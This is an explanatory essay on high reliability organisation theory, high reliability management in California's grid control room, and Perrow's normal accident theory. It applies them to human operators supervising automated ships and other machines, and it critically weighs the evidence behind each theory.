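# High reliability organisation theory and the human operators of autonomous systems

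## What high reliability organisations are, and what it means to supervise a machine

A high reliability organisation (HRO) runs hazardous technology under constant demand with far fewer serious failures than the hazard would suggest. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea in the 1980s after watching people at work on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and in electricity supply. Other writers turned their observations into principles that hospitals in particular have tried to adopt. One branch, high reliability management, concerns how control-room operators keep a critical service safe and continuous in real time. Researchers have since applied it to people who supervise underwater robots and ships that largely run themselves.

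On a supply ship beside an offshore oil platform, an operator sits at a console through the night watch. The ship is not anchored, so a computer reads its position and the wind and adjusts the thrusters to keep the hull a safe distance from the platform's legs. On most nights the operator watches, acknowledges a few messages and writes up the log. Rarely, a position sensor drifts and the computer follows the wrong signal. The operator then has a few minutes at most to notice and take over before the ship strikes the platform. What lets the operator, and the organisation around them, prevent a disaster that most operators never face in their careers?

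Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets the machine's goal and limits, monitors it as it steers itself from moment to moment, and intervenes when needed. Unlike a helmsman who steers by hand all day, a supervisor may go for months without practising the skill they will need in an emergency.

To step in at the right time, the supervisor needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Each part can fail separately. An operator may not see that a thruster is running near full power, or may see it and not realise that this is unusual in a calm sea, or may realise it and still not foresee that the ship will lose its position if the wind strengthens.

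It also matters whether the machine is automatic or autonomous. An automatic machine carries out actions its designers fixed in advance, as the position-keeping computer does. An autonomous machine chooses among possible actions to reach a goal, in situations its designers did not list one by one, as a crewless ship does when it works out how to pass a fishing boat. The boundary is blurred, so engineers often use a scale of levels of autonomy (LoA) instead, where each level describes how much the machine decides and does without a human. The supervisor of an automatic machine mostly has to check that it is working properly and that conditions still suit it. An autonomous machine can work properly and still choose badly, so its supervisor also has to judge its choices.

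### The Berkeley field studies

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began the research at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, and the organisational psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they were worried by a growing number of catastrophes for which organisations themselves seemed to be at fault, such as the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just argued, in his normal accident theory, that some technologies are so complex and leave so little slack that serious accidents are bound to happen. The group looked for organisations that should have failed by this reasoning but had not.

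Accounts differ slightly on which organisations the researchers studied. Roberts lists the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Bourrier (2011) writes in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the group started with the company's electricity operations and added Diablo Canyon later. The group's early article supports Bourrier's account, since it lists grid management as the third case. The researchers relied on observation and open conversation. Roberts explains that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because nobody yet knew enough about such organisations to write the right questions.

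For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two aircraft carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. On paper, a carrier should be a dangerous place to work even in peacetime, because much of the crew is very young, nearly all of it changes every forty months or so, and half the officers leave each year. In addition, no two ships are quite alike, and no manual explains how all the tasks fit together.

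The researchers thought the turnover helped. Because new people kept arriving, everyone except the most junior was teaching and learning at once, and newcomers' questions made the crew keep re-examining old procedures. Long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. This learning took time at sea, which is expensive. When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

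Authority also worked differently than the visitors had expected in a military hierarchy. Officers from different units planned the next day's flying by arguing and negotiating, and seldom needed a direct order to settle it. On the flight deck, where events moved too fast for anyone to consult a superior, even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to halt operations if they saw a danger. Superiors might review the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for halting operations unnecessarily.

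The clearest example of cross-checking came from the arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands. Four engines control the pull on the cables, and crews must set each one for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. If they set it for too much weight, the cable can tear out the tailhook, and if they set it for too little, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people listen in. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words until something departs from the expected pattern, and then they react almost at once.

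In April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* reached its 250,000th arrested landing, representing about a million engine settings, without a recorded setting error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced personnel recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors across the wider fleet in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million. The cross-checks seem to explain the good record, but crews did not record the errors they caught in time, so nobody can say how many accidents the checks prevented.

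The article also describes an early problem with automation. A computer system called ZOG, on the carrier *Carl Vinson*, could work as intended only if someone entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship operated. Probably no one in the Navy had that knowledge, and the researchers judged the requirement nearly impossible to meet without a large special effort. They also noticed that the Navy kept simple tools alongside advanced ones, such as the grease pencils sailors used to log data from sophisticated radar.

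Lessons from carrier crews apply only partly to people who supervise machines, because their working conditions differ. Rochlin and colleagues counted stability, routine and lack of challenge among the major threats to high reliability, because people in such conditions relax their vigilance. All three are absent on a carrier deck but present on the supply ship's night watch, which usually also has far fewer colleagues listening in. Air traffic control is a closer comparison because controllers stay in the job for years and follow fixed rules that keep aircraft well apart, so they work far from the limit.

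### What counts as a high reliability organisation

In 1990 Roberts proposed that an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed with catastrophic results tens of thousands of times and did not. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) point out in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* that the group measured performance in relative terms, such as collisions per aircraft movement or power cuts per hour of service. An HRO may therefore have accidents, as long as they are rare relative to the number of opportunities for them.

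The test works well for an organisation with a long and busy history, but it is of little use for a new one. If *n* independent trials have produced no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A million engine settings without a lost aircraft put the rate below roughly three in a million. A company whose crewless ships have completed a thousand uneventful voyages can claim only that its rate of disaster is probably below three in a thousand, a rate no shipowner would accept.

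Rochlin shifted the definition from an organisation's safety record to what its people do. In a 1993 passage quoted by Soule in *HRO2 Introduction to HRO*, he wrote that these organisations "have not just failed to fail". They had actively managed to avoid failure where the potential for error was high, so luck alone did not qualify an organisation. Bourrier reports that he came to regret the label because it suggested a fixed standard of performance, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Fieldwork had led him towards this view. According to Dekker and colleagues, the researchers arrived expecting operators to judge safety by counting errors and incidents, but found that operators hardly thought of safety in those terms. They talked instead about the work that kept operations safe and the surprises they still expected.

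The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins discussed how hard it is to decide which organisations qualify in *The Problem of Defining High Reliability Organisations*. His later article, *Issues in safety science*, lists HRO theory among the field's widely cited but problematic theories. Roberts reports the complaint that the many authors who use the term do not agree on its definition, and admits that the contributors to her own book do not agree either.

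The loose definition of a high reliability organisation is a serious problem when the label depends on the outcome. If a crew loses the label because it had an accident, no accident can count against the theory. For example, after the US Navy submarine *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing vessel, APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, published an account in which the crew had gone from a high to a low reliability organisation within hours, partly because two sailors had not questioned their captain.

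Roberts's reply to the critics is that Rochlin had already drawn fairly clear boundaries, with six criteria:

- The organisation must stay reliable or safe if it is to go on operating at all.
- It must also deliver a high level of service.
- It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity.
- It avoids learning its main task by trial and error, because the first error might be the last trial.
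- It must manage its technology actively, in real time, and keep enough flexibility for events that it can foresee only in outline.
- Outsiders will notice and criticise any decline in safety or service almost immediately.

Bourrier defends the original idea along similar lines. She argues that an organisation becomes an HRO because society demands that it never fail, and that many hazardous businesses do not face that demand. She notes that the theory's founders never counted NASA, the US space agency, as an HRO.

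This reply deals with the circularity, since an organisation can meet all six criteria and still have a disaster. But "high reliability" now mainly describes the demands on an organisation, not whether it meets them. The original studies could not establish which practices produce a good record, and the question remains open. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still starts by picking organisations that the researchers believe to be reliable. Features that all of these share may be necessary for reliability, but researchers can't tell whether they are sufficient without also studying organisations that had the same features and failed. La Porte gave much the same warning in 1996 to managers who hoped to copy the list.

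### The five principles at a console

In 1999, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew five habits of attention from the case studies, which Weick and Sutcliffe later popularised in their book *Managing the Unexpected*. As Dekker and colleagues explain, Weick thought that operators stay reliable by varying what they do as conditions change while keeping the same ways of making sense of events. He and his co-authors were writing about whole organisations, so applying these habits to one person watching a machine takes some interpretation.

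The first is preoccupation with failure. People treat a small lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere in the system, and they do not take past success as proof of competence. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* applies this to a single pilot, who would review lookout and airspace habits in detail after a minor incursion instead of waiting for a near collision. The operator on the supply ship would report a position sensor that dropped out for three seconds, even though it came back and the computer compensated. Automation makes this harder because when a machine corrects its own faults, the supervisor may never learn of a near miss unless someone goes through the logs.

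Reluctance to simplify means distrusting the first convenient explanation. In aviation, according to Flight Safety Australia, this includes avoiding the label "pilot error" and assuming that a tripped circuit breaker indicates a real problem on the aircraft. Someone supervising a machine faces the same temptation to simplify whenever an odd reading clears by itself and could be dismissed as a "sensor glitch". Organisations encourage reluctance to simplify by rotating jobs and hiring people with unusual backgrounds, who are less likely to share one stock explanation.

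Sensitivity to operations is an up-to-date picture of the whole operation as it runs. It overlaps with situation awareness, and PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety website, treats the two as the same. Weick and his co-authors, however, thought people build the picture together, because each person's attention covers only part of it. For a supervisor, the picture includes the machine's current mode, the sensors it relies on and how close it is to its limits. It also includes things that colleagues know about but the screen does not show, such as a diver in the water or a crane about to swing.

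Commitment to resilience means accepting that some surprises will get through and preparing to contain them. For a supervisor, this mostly means practising taking control, including with the automation off and with crude instruments. The Berkeley researchers saw some value in the Navy's slowness to replace old equipment. Dekker and colleagues report that a mixture of old and new equipment let crews keep working even without electricity and kept operators' skills in use. An owner who removes the manual controls because nobody touches them saves money, but operators can no longer practise with them.

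Deference to expertise means that in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. The carrier's rule for stopping flights applies directly here, so the person at the console may halt the machine without asking, and nobody punishes a needless stop. But a supervisor may be the first to see a machine behave strangely and have little idea why, whereas a sailor on deck usually understands the danger in front of them. The engineer who could explain the behaviour may work for a supplier in another country, so deferring to expertise requires both a stop button and a way to reach that engineer at any hour.

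### Does adopting the principles improve results?

The evidence is limited and comes mostly from hospitals. PSNet notes that few studies report any effect on patient safety. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched three databases for work from 2016 to 2025 and selected eleven studies from 3,305 records. They conclude that adoption is associated with better patient safety, but the individual results are more mixed, and the reviewers did not grade the studies for quality.

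One encouraging result comes from a project that trained staff at 32 children's hospitals in the principles. Serious safety events fell by 32 per cent over three years, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. A fall over time can have other causes, though. The best check on this is a study by Sawyer and colleagues of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former US soldiers. It compared 18 facilities that adopted the principles first with 121 others. Staff at the early adopters reported more safety events and saw larger improvements in teamwork and openness about errors. Recorded adverse events rose slightly at the early adopters and fell at the others, and serious safety events did not differ between the groups.

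These numbers are hard to interpret because the programmes encourage people to report events, so a rise may reflect more harm or more honest reporting. Serious events are a better measure because they are difficult to overlook, and the comparison found no benefit on that measure. In another study in the review, of 25 children's hospitals, serious harm had a significant link with a hospital's score for safety culture but not with its overall score for high reliability.

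The principles do not seem to protect staff from injury either. *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation on patient handling injury* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) looked at 124 Veterans Health Administration facilities and found no association between adoption and injuries from lifting and moving patients. The test was weak, though, because the principles had taken hold almost as well in facilities that started in 2022 as in those that started in 2019, with average scores of 3.75 and 3.83 on a five-point scale.

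Air traffic control is closer to the supervision of machines. *High Reliability Organisations in a Changing World* (Prowle, Biedermann and colleagues, 2024) studied one German and one British provider, using 17 interviews with managers and 672 internal documents. It found that practice matched the five principles closely in operations but much less in departments such as finance and personnel. None of the documents mentioned the theory, so the providers had arrived at these practices some other way, and many managers credited regulation.

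Prowle and colleagues are sometimes generous in matching their evidence to the principles. They count how often words such as "safety" occur, and they treat the rule that three people must sign each document as a sign of deference to expertise. They interviewed no controllers below management level. They list higher efficiency and effectiveness among their highlights, but they did not compare the two providers' results with those of any organisation that works differently. The Berkeley group based its account partly on air traffic control, so finding the principles there is little evidence of what a shipping company would gain by adopting them.

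## How control-room operators keep a system reliable from hour to hour

When the Berkeley researchers studied electricity supply, one company, Pacific Gas and Electric, generated power, transmitted it and delivered it to customers. By 2001 California had split up these functions. Separate firms owned many of the power stations and sold their output for profit, while a new non-profit body, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), ran the high-voltage grid without owning any stations or lines. Emery Roe, a policy analyst, and Paul Schulman, a political scientist, wanted to know how anyone could keep the electricity supply reliable in such a system. They called their answer high reliability management (HRM).

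### The California study

Roe and Schulman's *High Reliability Management* (2008) follows CAISO from 2001 to 2006, starting during an electricity crisis in which California ran short of power several times. Roe and Schulman say in *Reliability and Risk* (2016) that their research there lasted more than seven years. They watched and questioned the people who run the grid minute by minute, chiefly the dispatchers who order power stations to raise or lower their output.

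Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, and the grid can collapse if they drift too far apart. CAISO balances about 80 per cent of California's demand and manages some 26,000 circuit miles of line, according to its *Summer Readiness 2025 Training* (2025). It relies on other companies, including power station owners, who must follow its instructions accurately and tell it at once if a plant cannot comply.

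Roe and Schulman call a service reliable if it is safe and continuous, even at peak demand or in turbulent conditions. Operators judge a control room's reliability by whether it can avoid the next failure, however well it has performed in the past.

By this standard, CAISO did better in the crisis than its reputation suggests. Rolling blackouts, in which operators briefly cut off one district after another, hit California on six days in 2001, for no more than 30 hours in all. Operators cut between 300 and 1,000 megawatts at a time, while the state's load averaged around 30,000 megawatts. The lost energy was slightly more than 14,000 megawatt-hours, or less than one hour's supply for each household.

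That average makes the result look better than it was, because the outages were not spread evenly among the people who lost power. Nobody has comparable figures for the years before the crisis, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether reliability fell. The numbers also leave out price. Pacific Gas and Electric, which had to buy power for more than it could charge its customers, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Roe and Schulman therefore found only that the control room kept the service nearly continuous while the market around it was failing.

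### Steady output from unsteady input

A nuclear power station achieves reliability by keeping its surroundings steady. Schulman and Roe, in *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability crisis management* (2011), describe how guards and fences keep intruders out, the plant runs at a constant level regardless of customer demand, and regulation shields its owner from competitors. Because so little changes from outside, staff can follow standard procedures and detailed plans, and the output stays steady.

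Grid operators can't keep conditions on the grid constant. A distant fire may knock out a line, a generator may fail without warning, and demand climbs through the day and drops in the evening. Operators have to adapt to these changes. Dispatchers can bring reserve generators on, order others to cut back, or reroute power to relieve a congested line.

Schulman and Roe explain this with requisite variety, a concept they take from the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it faces. In the simplest version, any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. With *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses, even a perfect controller cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. An operator who faces twelve kinds of disturbance with three responses will see at least four different outcomes.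 To get the same acceptable outcome every time, the operator needs twelve responses.

The arithmetic shows why spare options matter, but they are hard to count in practice. Ten gas-fired generators on one pipeline count as ten options if a generator breaks down, but all ten stop if the pipeline fails. A generator that needs six hours to start can't help with a shortage expected in ten minutes.

Operators' instructions must also be easy to reverse. A dispatcher can raise a plant's output at 3.00 and lower it again at 3.10, much as an air traffic controller can change an aircraft's height and then change it back. Company policies and regulations are harder to reverse, or "sticky", as Schulman and Roe put it. This is usually for good reason, since an organisation needs rules that last, but such rules cause problems when managers apply them to work that depends on quick reversals.

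### What reliability professionals know

Roe and Schulman call the people who do this work reliability professionals. These professionals combine formal knowledge of a system with experience of running it, and take personal responsibility for keeping it reliable. In *Making the Most of Mess*, Roe (2013) maps their knowledge on two scales, one running from formal principles to experience and the other from the whole system to a single event.

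Designers work at one corner of this map, using formal principles that should hold for the whole system. A typical grid rule is that the system must survive the sudden loss of any one line or power station. Someone reacting to a single event by experience alone, such as an engineer at a smoking transformer, works at the opposite corner. Roe argues that neither can run the system alone, because designers cannot foresee every case and people absorbed in one emergency lose track of the rest of the system.

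Reliability professionals work between general design rules and individual cases, and Roe says they need three skills. Pattern recognition draws on experience of many cases across the whole system. Scenario formulation adapts a general principle to local conditions. Translation turns patterns and scenarios into reliable service when people need it. For instance, a dispatcher might know that demand stays high later into the evening on the third day of a heatwave because buildings have stored the heat. The dispatcher combines this pattern with the design rule to work out what to do if the northern line fails after six o'clock, and which hydroelectric plant to call first.

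Operators build up a stock of such scenarios, adding to it after each surprise. Schulman and Roe link this to the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts under time pressure. Klein found that experts recognise the type of situation, think of an action that usually works, and run through it in their minds to see whether it will work this time. They seldom compare a list of alternatives.

Klein and Daniel Kahneman argued in 2009 that intuition of this kind is trustworthy only where the same cues regularly accompany the same conditions. Schulman and Roe add that a breakdown in those regularities is itself a warning. An operator who no longer recognises what the grid is doing therefore has reason for concern, even if every reading is still within its limits.

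Translation is the least developed part of the theory. In his 2013 review of *Making the Most of Mess*, Karl Weick was surprised that Roe gave so little attention to such a crucial skill. Without a fuller account of it, trainers who know what a good operator can do still don't know how to teach it.

### The four performance modes

Roe and Schulman classify operating conditions by volatility and option variety. Volatility is the extent to which operators face events they cannot predict or control. Option variety is the range of resources and actions with which operators could still meet the reliability requirement. Together, these give four performance modes, each with its own main risk.

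| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| **Low volatility** | Just-in-case: keep reserves ready. Risk: complacency | Just-this-way: impose one emergency plan on everyone. Risk: non-compliance |
| **High volatility** | Just-in-time: put together a solution as events unfold. Risk: misjudgement | Just-for-now: patch the problem and hope to escape. Risk: traps of the operators' own making |

Volatility may give operators more trouble than heavy demand. They can prepare for a 5,000-megawatt rise in demand if it happens as forecast, so an unexpected swing of only 500 megawatts may be harder to manage.

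In just-in-case mode, operators have large reserves and face few surprises. Roe calls this the ideal state for a manager, though not for an economist, who sees expensive equipment standing idle. The risk is complacency, which researchers have studied in experiments with people who monitor automation. Operators may not notice when conditions become less stable or their reserves shrink.

Just-in-time mode begins when conditions become unstable but operators still have plenty of options. Solutions that worked before may fail, so operators combine whatever is available into one that is just good enough, just when they need it. The grid's many connections help by offering several routes to the same result. But operators have to track many things at once and decide fast, so they may misjudge the situation. Roe's 2013 book renames this mode "just-on-time" to avoid confusion with just-in-time manufacturing,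 which cuts spare stock and backup suppliers, whereas operators in this mode depend on having substitutes.

When conditions stay unstable and options run low, operators fall into just-for-now mode. They keep a generator running past its maintenance date or ask a tired colleague to stay another hour. Such a step may be harmless on an ordinary day, but here it keeps the system going by using up capacity they will need later. Operators told Roe and Schulman that they greatly disliked working this way. Some had to break an official rule to avoid a worse error. Roe thinks long periods in this mode also erode operators' skill, because they spend their time on quick fixes and never develop better practices.

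In just-this-way mode, operators can do little except reduce the volatility itself. They declare an emergency and give everyone the same orders, such as a schedule of blackouts, which works only if people obey. During the crisis, the state's utilities commission considered taking over the control room's power to declare an emergency. All the operators Schulman and Roe spoke to saw this as a threat to their last resort, and the commission did not go ahead.

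The bottom-right and top-right boxes of the table are less separate than they look. With few options left, operators in the volatile conditions of just-for-now give orders that create the calm conditions of just-this-way. Roe accepts that the boundaries between modes are not sharp, but this one matters for testing the theory, because an observer who classifies an hour by its volatility could put it in different boxes before and after the same order.

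In Roe's account, every mode carries some risk. Operators stay reliable by moving between modes as conditions change, and each move exchanges one risk for another. They are in the worst position outside all four modes, in what engineers call unstudied conditions, where they recognise no pattern and have no scenario that fits.

The two dimensions also provide a practical check on any proposed change, including the later software changes at CAISO, by asking how it will affect operators' options and volatility. More standby generators, for example, add options but do not make demand easier to predict, whereas a better weather forecast only reduces surprises. In his review, Weick welcomes this check but complains that Roe says much about preserving options and little about reducing volatility.

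### One hot day, in invented numbers

If a grid's largest single source of power supplied 1,500 megawatts, for example, its operators would always have to hold at least that much in reserve in case that source failed.

| Time | Demand (MW) | Available supply (MW) | Reserve (MW) | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 34,000 | 44,000 | 10,000 | Just-in-case |
| 13.00 | 39,000 | 43,000 | 4,000 | Just-in-time |
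| 16.00 | 41,000 | 42,200 | 1,200 | Just-for-now |
| 17.30, before cuts | 41,300 | 41,500 | 200 | Just-for-now |
| 17.30, after cuts | 40,000 | 41,500 | 1,500 | Just-this-way |

When demand is following the forecast at ten in the morning and the dispatcher has a dozen spare generators, the danger is that nobody checks them. If one has a faulty valve, a careful dispatcher finds out then, while the others can easily cover for it.

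By one o'clock a wildfire is moving towards a major transmission line, and demand is swinging several hundred megawatts above and below the forecast, but the reserve is still well above the minimum. The dispatcher starts two hydroelectric plants, reroutes power away from the fire, then reverses part of that order when the wind changes. The dispatcher has several good options, and the main danger is choosing badly in a hurry.

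Smoke then forces the line out of service. At four o'clock the reserve is 300 megawatts below the minimum, even with a 700-megawatt generator still running that should have stopped for maintenance at noon. Without it, the reserve would be 500 megawatts. The dispatcher could stop the generator and immediately cut off 1,000 megawatts of customer demand, or keep it running and hope that demand soon falls.

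The dispatcher keeps it running, and at half past five it breaks down. The reserve drops to 200 megawatts, and the dispatcher has to cut off customers using 1,300 megawatts, more than would have been enough at four. If the local utilities cut only 900 megawatts, the reserve recovers to just 1,100 and the grid is still exposed.

The four o'clock decision may have been sound, even though people later lost power. It kept everyone supplied for another ninety minutes, and nobody would have lost power if demand had peaked half an hour earlier. In just-for-now mode, a gamble and a sound judgement can look the same until the outcome is known, so these decisions are hard to review fairly afterwards.

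### Bandwidths and early warnings

Operators keep a grid within a bandwidth, a range of conditions in which the service is safe and continuous, rather than at one perfect setting. *High-reliability bandwidth management in large technical systems* (Roe, Schulman and colleagues, 2005) developed the idea from two case studies. Regulations set some limits and operators set others, for example by informally holding more reserve than the rules require.

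One North American standard from the years of the CAISO study is an example of an official bandwidth. Operators measured the gap between their area's actual and scheduled power exchange with its neighbours, corrected for the grid's frequency, and averaged it over each ten-minute period. The average had to stay within a fixed limit in at least 90 per cent of these periods each month. A thirty-day month has 4,320 periods, so an operator could exceed the limit in 432 of them and still comply.

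Before a serious failure, conditions often pass through what Schulman calls a precursor zone, where the system still works but the chance of a bad error has risen. In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Schulman (2015) placed this zone between a core of normal operation and a region of uncertainty. In an essay on error, Schulman (2021) lists physical precursors such as high temperatures, lost backup equipment and failed sensors. He also includes conditions among the staff, such as a noisy control room, an overloaded operator, or two departments that have stopped trusting each other.

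Operators aim to act on the precursor to a failure without waiting for the failure itself. They may shut down a nuclear reactor because they don't understand its condition, and a pilot may refuse to fly. Operators don't need to know exactly what is wrong, since losing the ability to predict the system is reason enough to stop. Schulman writes that high reliability organisations accept errors of excess caution to prevent errors of overconfidence.

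But stopping protects some systems better than others. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, but it is usually safer than one running in an unknown state. A grid operator who stops supplying power causes the failure they are meant to prevent. Similarly, the ship beside the oil platform drifts if its thrusters stop. For systems like the grid and the ship, an early warning is useful only if it arrives while the operator can still bring the system to a safe state.

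Researchers also disagree about how often warnings precede accidents. Schulman argues that major accidents very seldom have unknowable causes. He says that at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, someone knew or should have known what was wrong, but the information did not reach the right people or they disregarded it. The sociologist John Downer, whom Schulman quotes, holds that some failures are inherently unpredictable. Schulman's examples can't settle the dispute, because investigators who know how an accident ended can nearly always find a warning that looks obvious in hindsight. A fairer test would also count how often similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

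### The crisis before the blackout

For most people an electricity crisis starts when the lights go out. Schulman and Roe argue that it starts earlier for operators, when they meet or expect conditions in which they can no longer recognise patterns and form scenarios. They describe a crisis cycle with two low points, the loss of options for operators and the loss of service for the public.

The invented hot day follows this cycle. The dispatcher was in trouble by four o'clock, while every customer still had power. When the public crisis began at half past five, the dispatcher was starting to regain some room to act, because the blackout had restored the reserve.

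A crisis can therefore begin well before any visible event. Schulman and Roe give the example of a flood control centre whose forecasting models fail during the five days before a storm, although the public sees only the flood. Similarly, a company that counts only accidents and interruptions would record a month as uneventful even if its operators had repeatedly run out of options.

Operators need a different kind of attention during recovery. In a simulation that Schulman and Roe observed, they had to apply basic design principles to one small part of the system. A shift manager said he had "never stared so hard at such a small piece" of transmission line. Setbacks are common, and operators often have to deal with them before senior managers hear of them. When service returns, operators reach a "new normal", in which they know more scenarios but may face new rules that restrict what they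 can do.

Schulman and Roe use this cycle to derive a way to judge crisis leadership. They propose asking whether leaders protected the operators' ability to understand and solve problems, because floods, fires and earthquakes differ too much to compare leaders by acres burned or lives lost. Evaluators could check whether communication lines stayed open, interview the team afterwards and examine records of its actions. Schulman and Roe think the best evidence during the crisis itself comes from talking to the operators.

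Leaders who arrive late can do harm by simplifying the problem or reorganising the work when operators are already recovering the system. After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake cut off power across the area, the director of Pacific Gas and Electric's distribution unit said the unit recovered successfully because supervisors "just stayed the hell out of the way".

The proposal gives great weight to the operators' own view, but a calm, cohesive team may be wrong, and its members would still report that all was well. Schulman and Roe concede that a high score would not guarantee a good outcome. They have not shown how an evaluator could tell whether a leader had interfered with a competent control room or rightly overruled a mistaken one.

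### How far one control room can support a theory

Research on disasters usually has too many possible causes to consider and too few cases to compare. Control rooms provide more cases, because operators often drift towards the edge of their bandwidth and usually recover, and the control room's computers record much of what happens. Schulman and Roe report that researchers have used these records to build indicators of how well operators solve problems. They cite their 2008 book for quantitative work on how the capacity to manage crises rises and falls, but their article gives no figures showing how strong the results are.

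If such data showed that bandwidth breaches clustered in hours with high volatility and few options, the pattern would fit equally well with HRM and with the plain idea that people make more mistakes when work is hard. The claim specific to HRM is that operators stay reliable by changing modes. To test it, researchers would have to compare shifts under similar conditions and see whether the teams that changed modes sooner had fewer breaches. They would also have to classify the modes without knowing how each shift turned out.

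De Bruijne's *Networked reliability* (2006) compared CAISO with a second case, KPN Mobile, a Dutch telephone company that had also moved into a competitive market. He found that reliability in both depended increasingly on what control rooms did in real time. His 2007 conference paper of the same title drew on a wider group of field studies in water, electricity and mobile telephony, with more than 130 interviews and long periods of observation. Splitting up the old monopolies had weakened every condition that earlier researchers associated with high reliability. Staff had less information and less control over equipment, yet the services stayed more or less as reliable as before.

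That finding is a problem for the older lists of HRO features, since an organisation can apparently lose many of those features and still perform well. It supports HRM only if operators' real-time skill compensated for the loss. De Bruijne's evidence is consistent with that, but equipment built with generous margins in the monopoly years could also have kept services going for a time. He writes that high reliability theory "falls short of a causal theory", and his study does not resolve this because it had no comparable network whose operators lacked the skill.

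Roe looks for wider support in a database of infrastructure failures compiled by the Dutch research organisation TNO. It held 1,749 incidents from 29 European countries. The researchers classed 1,017 as isolated and recorded 769 instances of an incident starting or resulting from a chain of failures, counting some incidents twice. Chains were rarer than most theoretical studies had assumed. Roe suggests that operators were managing the connections between systems well, though he admits this is speculation. The connections may instead have been weaker than the theorists thought.

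A more serious weakness appears when Roe applies the theory to finance. He argues that bankers in late 2008 were working outside all four modes, and concludes that they can't have been managing reliably, or they would not have ended up where they did. This reasoning is circular, like the definition of an HRO. Weick admired the 2008 book's detailed picture of dispatchers, but could not tell what a comparable day's work would look like in public policy.

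Roe and Schulman later studied other infrastructure around San Francisco Bay and the nearby river delta, including water supply, levees, ports and railways. The later work covered more kinds of system, but the researchers and most of the concepts were the same. In *A National Academy of Reliable Infrastructure Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Roe calls for regular assessments of control rooms after disasters, which he says would establish a body of evidence on how changes to management affect reliability.

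Schulman and Roe limit their approach to critical infrastructure that has a control room and a legal duty to provide a reliable service, and they do not claim that it suits every crisis. Schulman adds in an essay that high reliability organisations understand their technology well, through physical principles and long experience, and have controls that change its condition in known ways. Much of that description can fit the operator of a position-keeping ship. Someone supervising a crewless vessel that plans its own route may have fewer controls and little experience of the choices the vessel will make.

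## Whether reliability survives complexity and automation

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident even if their designers, managers and operators all do good work. HRO researchers replied that certain organisations run such systems for decades without a disaster. Automation matters to this dispute because it can make a system harder to understand and leave its operators less time and fewer ways to correct it.

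### Perrow's argument and the HRO reply

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started, to replace it. The operators saw the pressure rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, while the pressure in the core was falling. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill up, so they cut back the pumps, and more than half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own.

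Perrow starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail at times. Engineers add backups and alarms for this reason. HRO researchers accept Perrow's premise, and their principle of preoccupation with failure depends on it.

He then argues that in some systems small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, which he calls interactive complexity. On an assembly line, a fault halfway along does not interact in strange ways with one near the end. But a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first stage can show up as a puzzling temperature in the second. A plant with 100 parts that can fail also has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and nearly four million possible sets of four, too many for anyone to study. Operators who face a new combination usually assume that something familiar is happening.

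HRO theorists reply that good organisations know their technology unusually well. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, who wrote in 1991 that people in HROs "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". These people also fear that they have missed something, and they rehearse rare events through simulations and stories so that they don't have to learn from real disasters.

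Three Mile Island seems to support this reply, because there had been a clear warning. In September 1977 a relief valve failed in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the pumps. The reactor was running at only about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, urged the company to alert other plants, but it did so only after the accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, doubts that any organisation could act on every such warning. Power companies were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and it was clear only in hindsight which one mattered.

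Complexity alone does not cause a disaster if people have time to work out what is wrong. Perrow therefore next adds the condition of tight coupling, in which one event quickly causes the next and there is little slack for correction. He treats complexity and coupling as separate properties, so a system can have either without the other.

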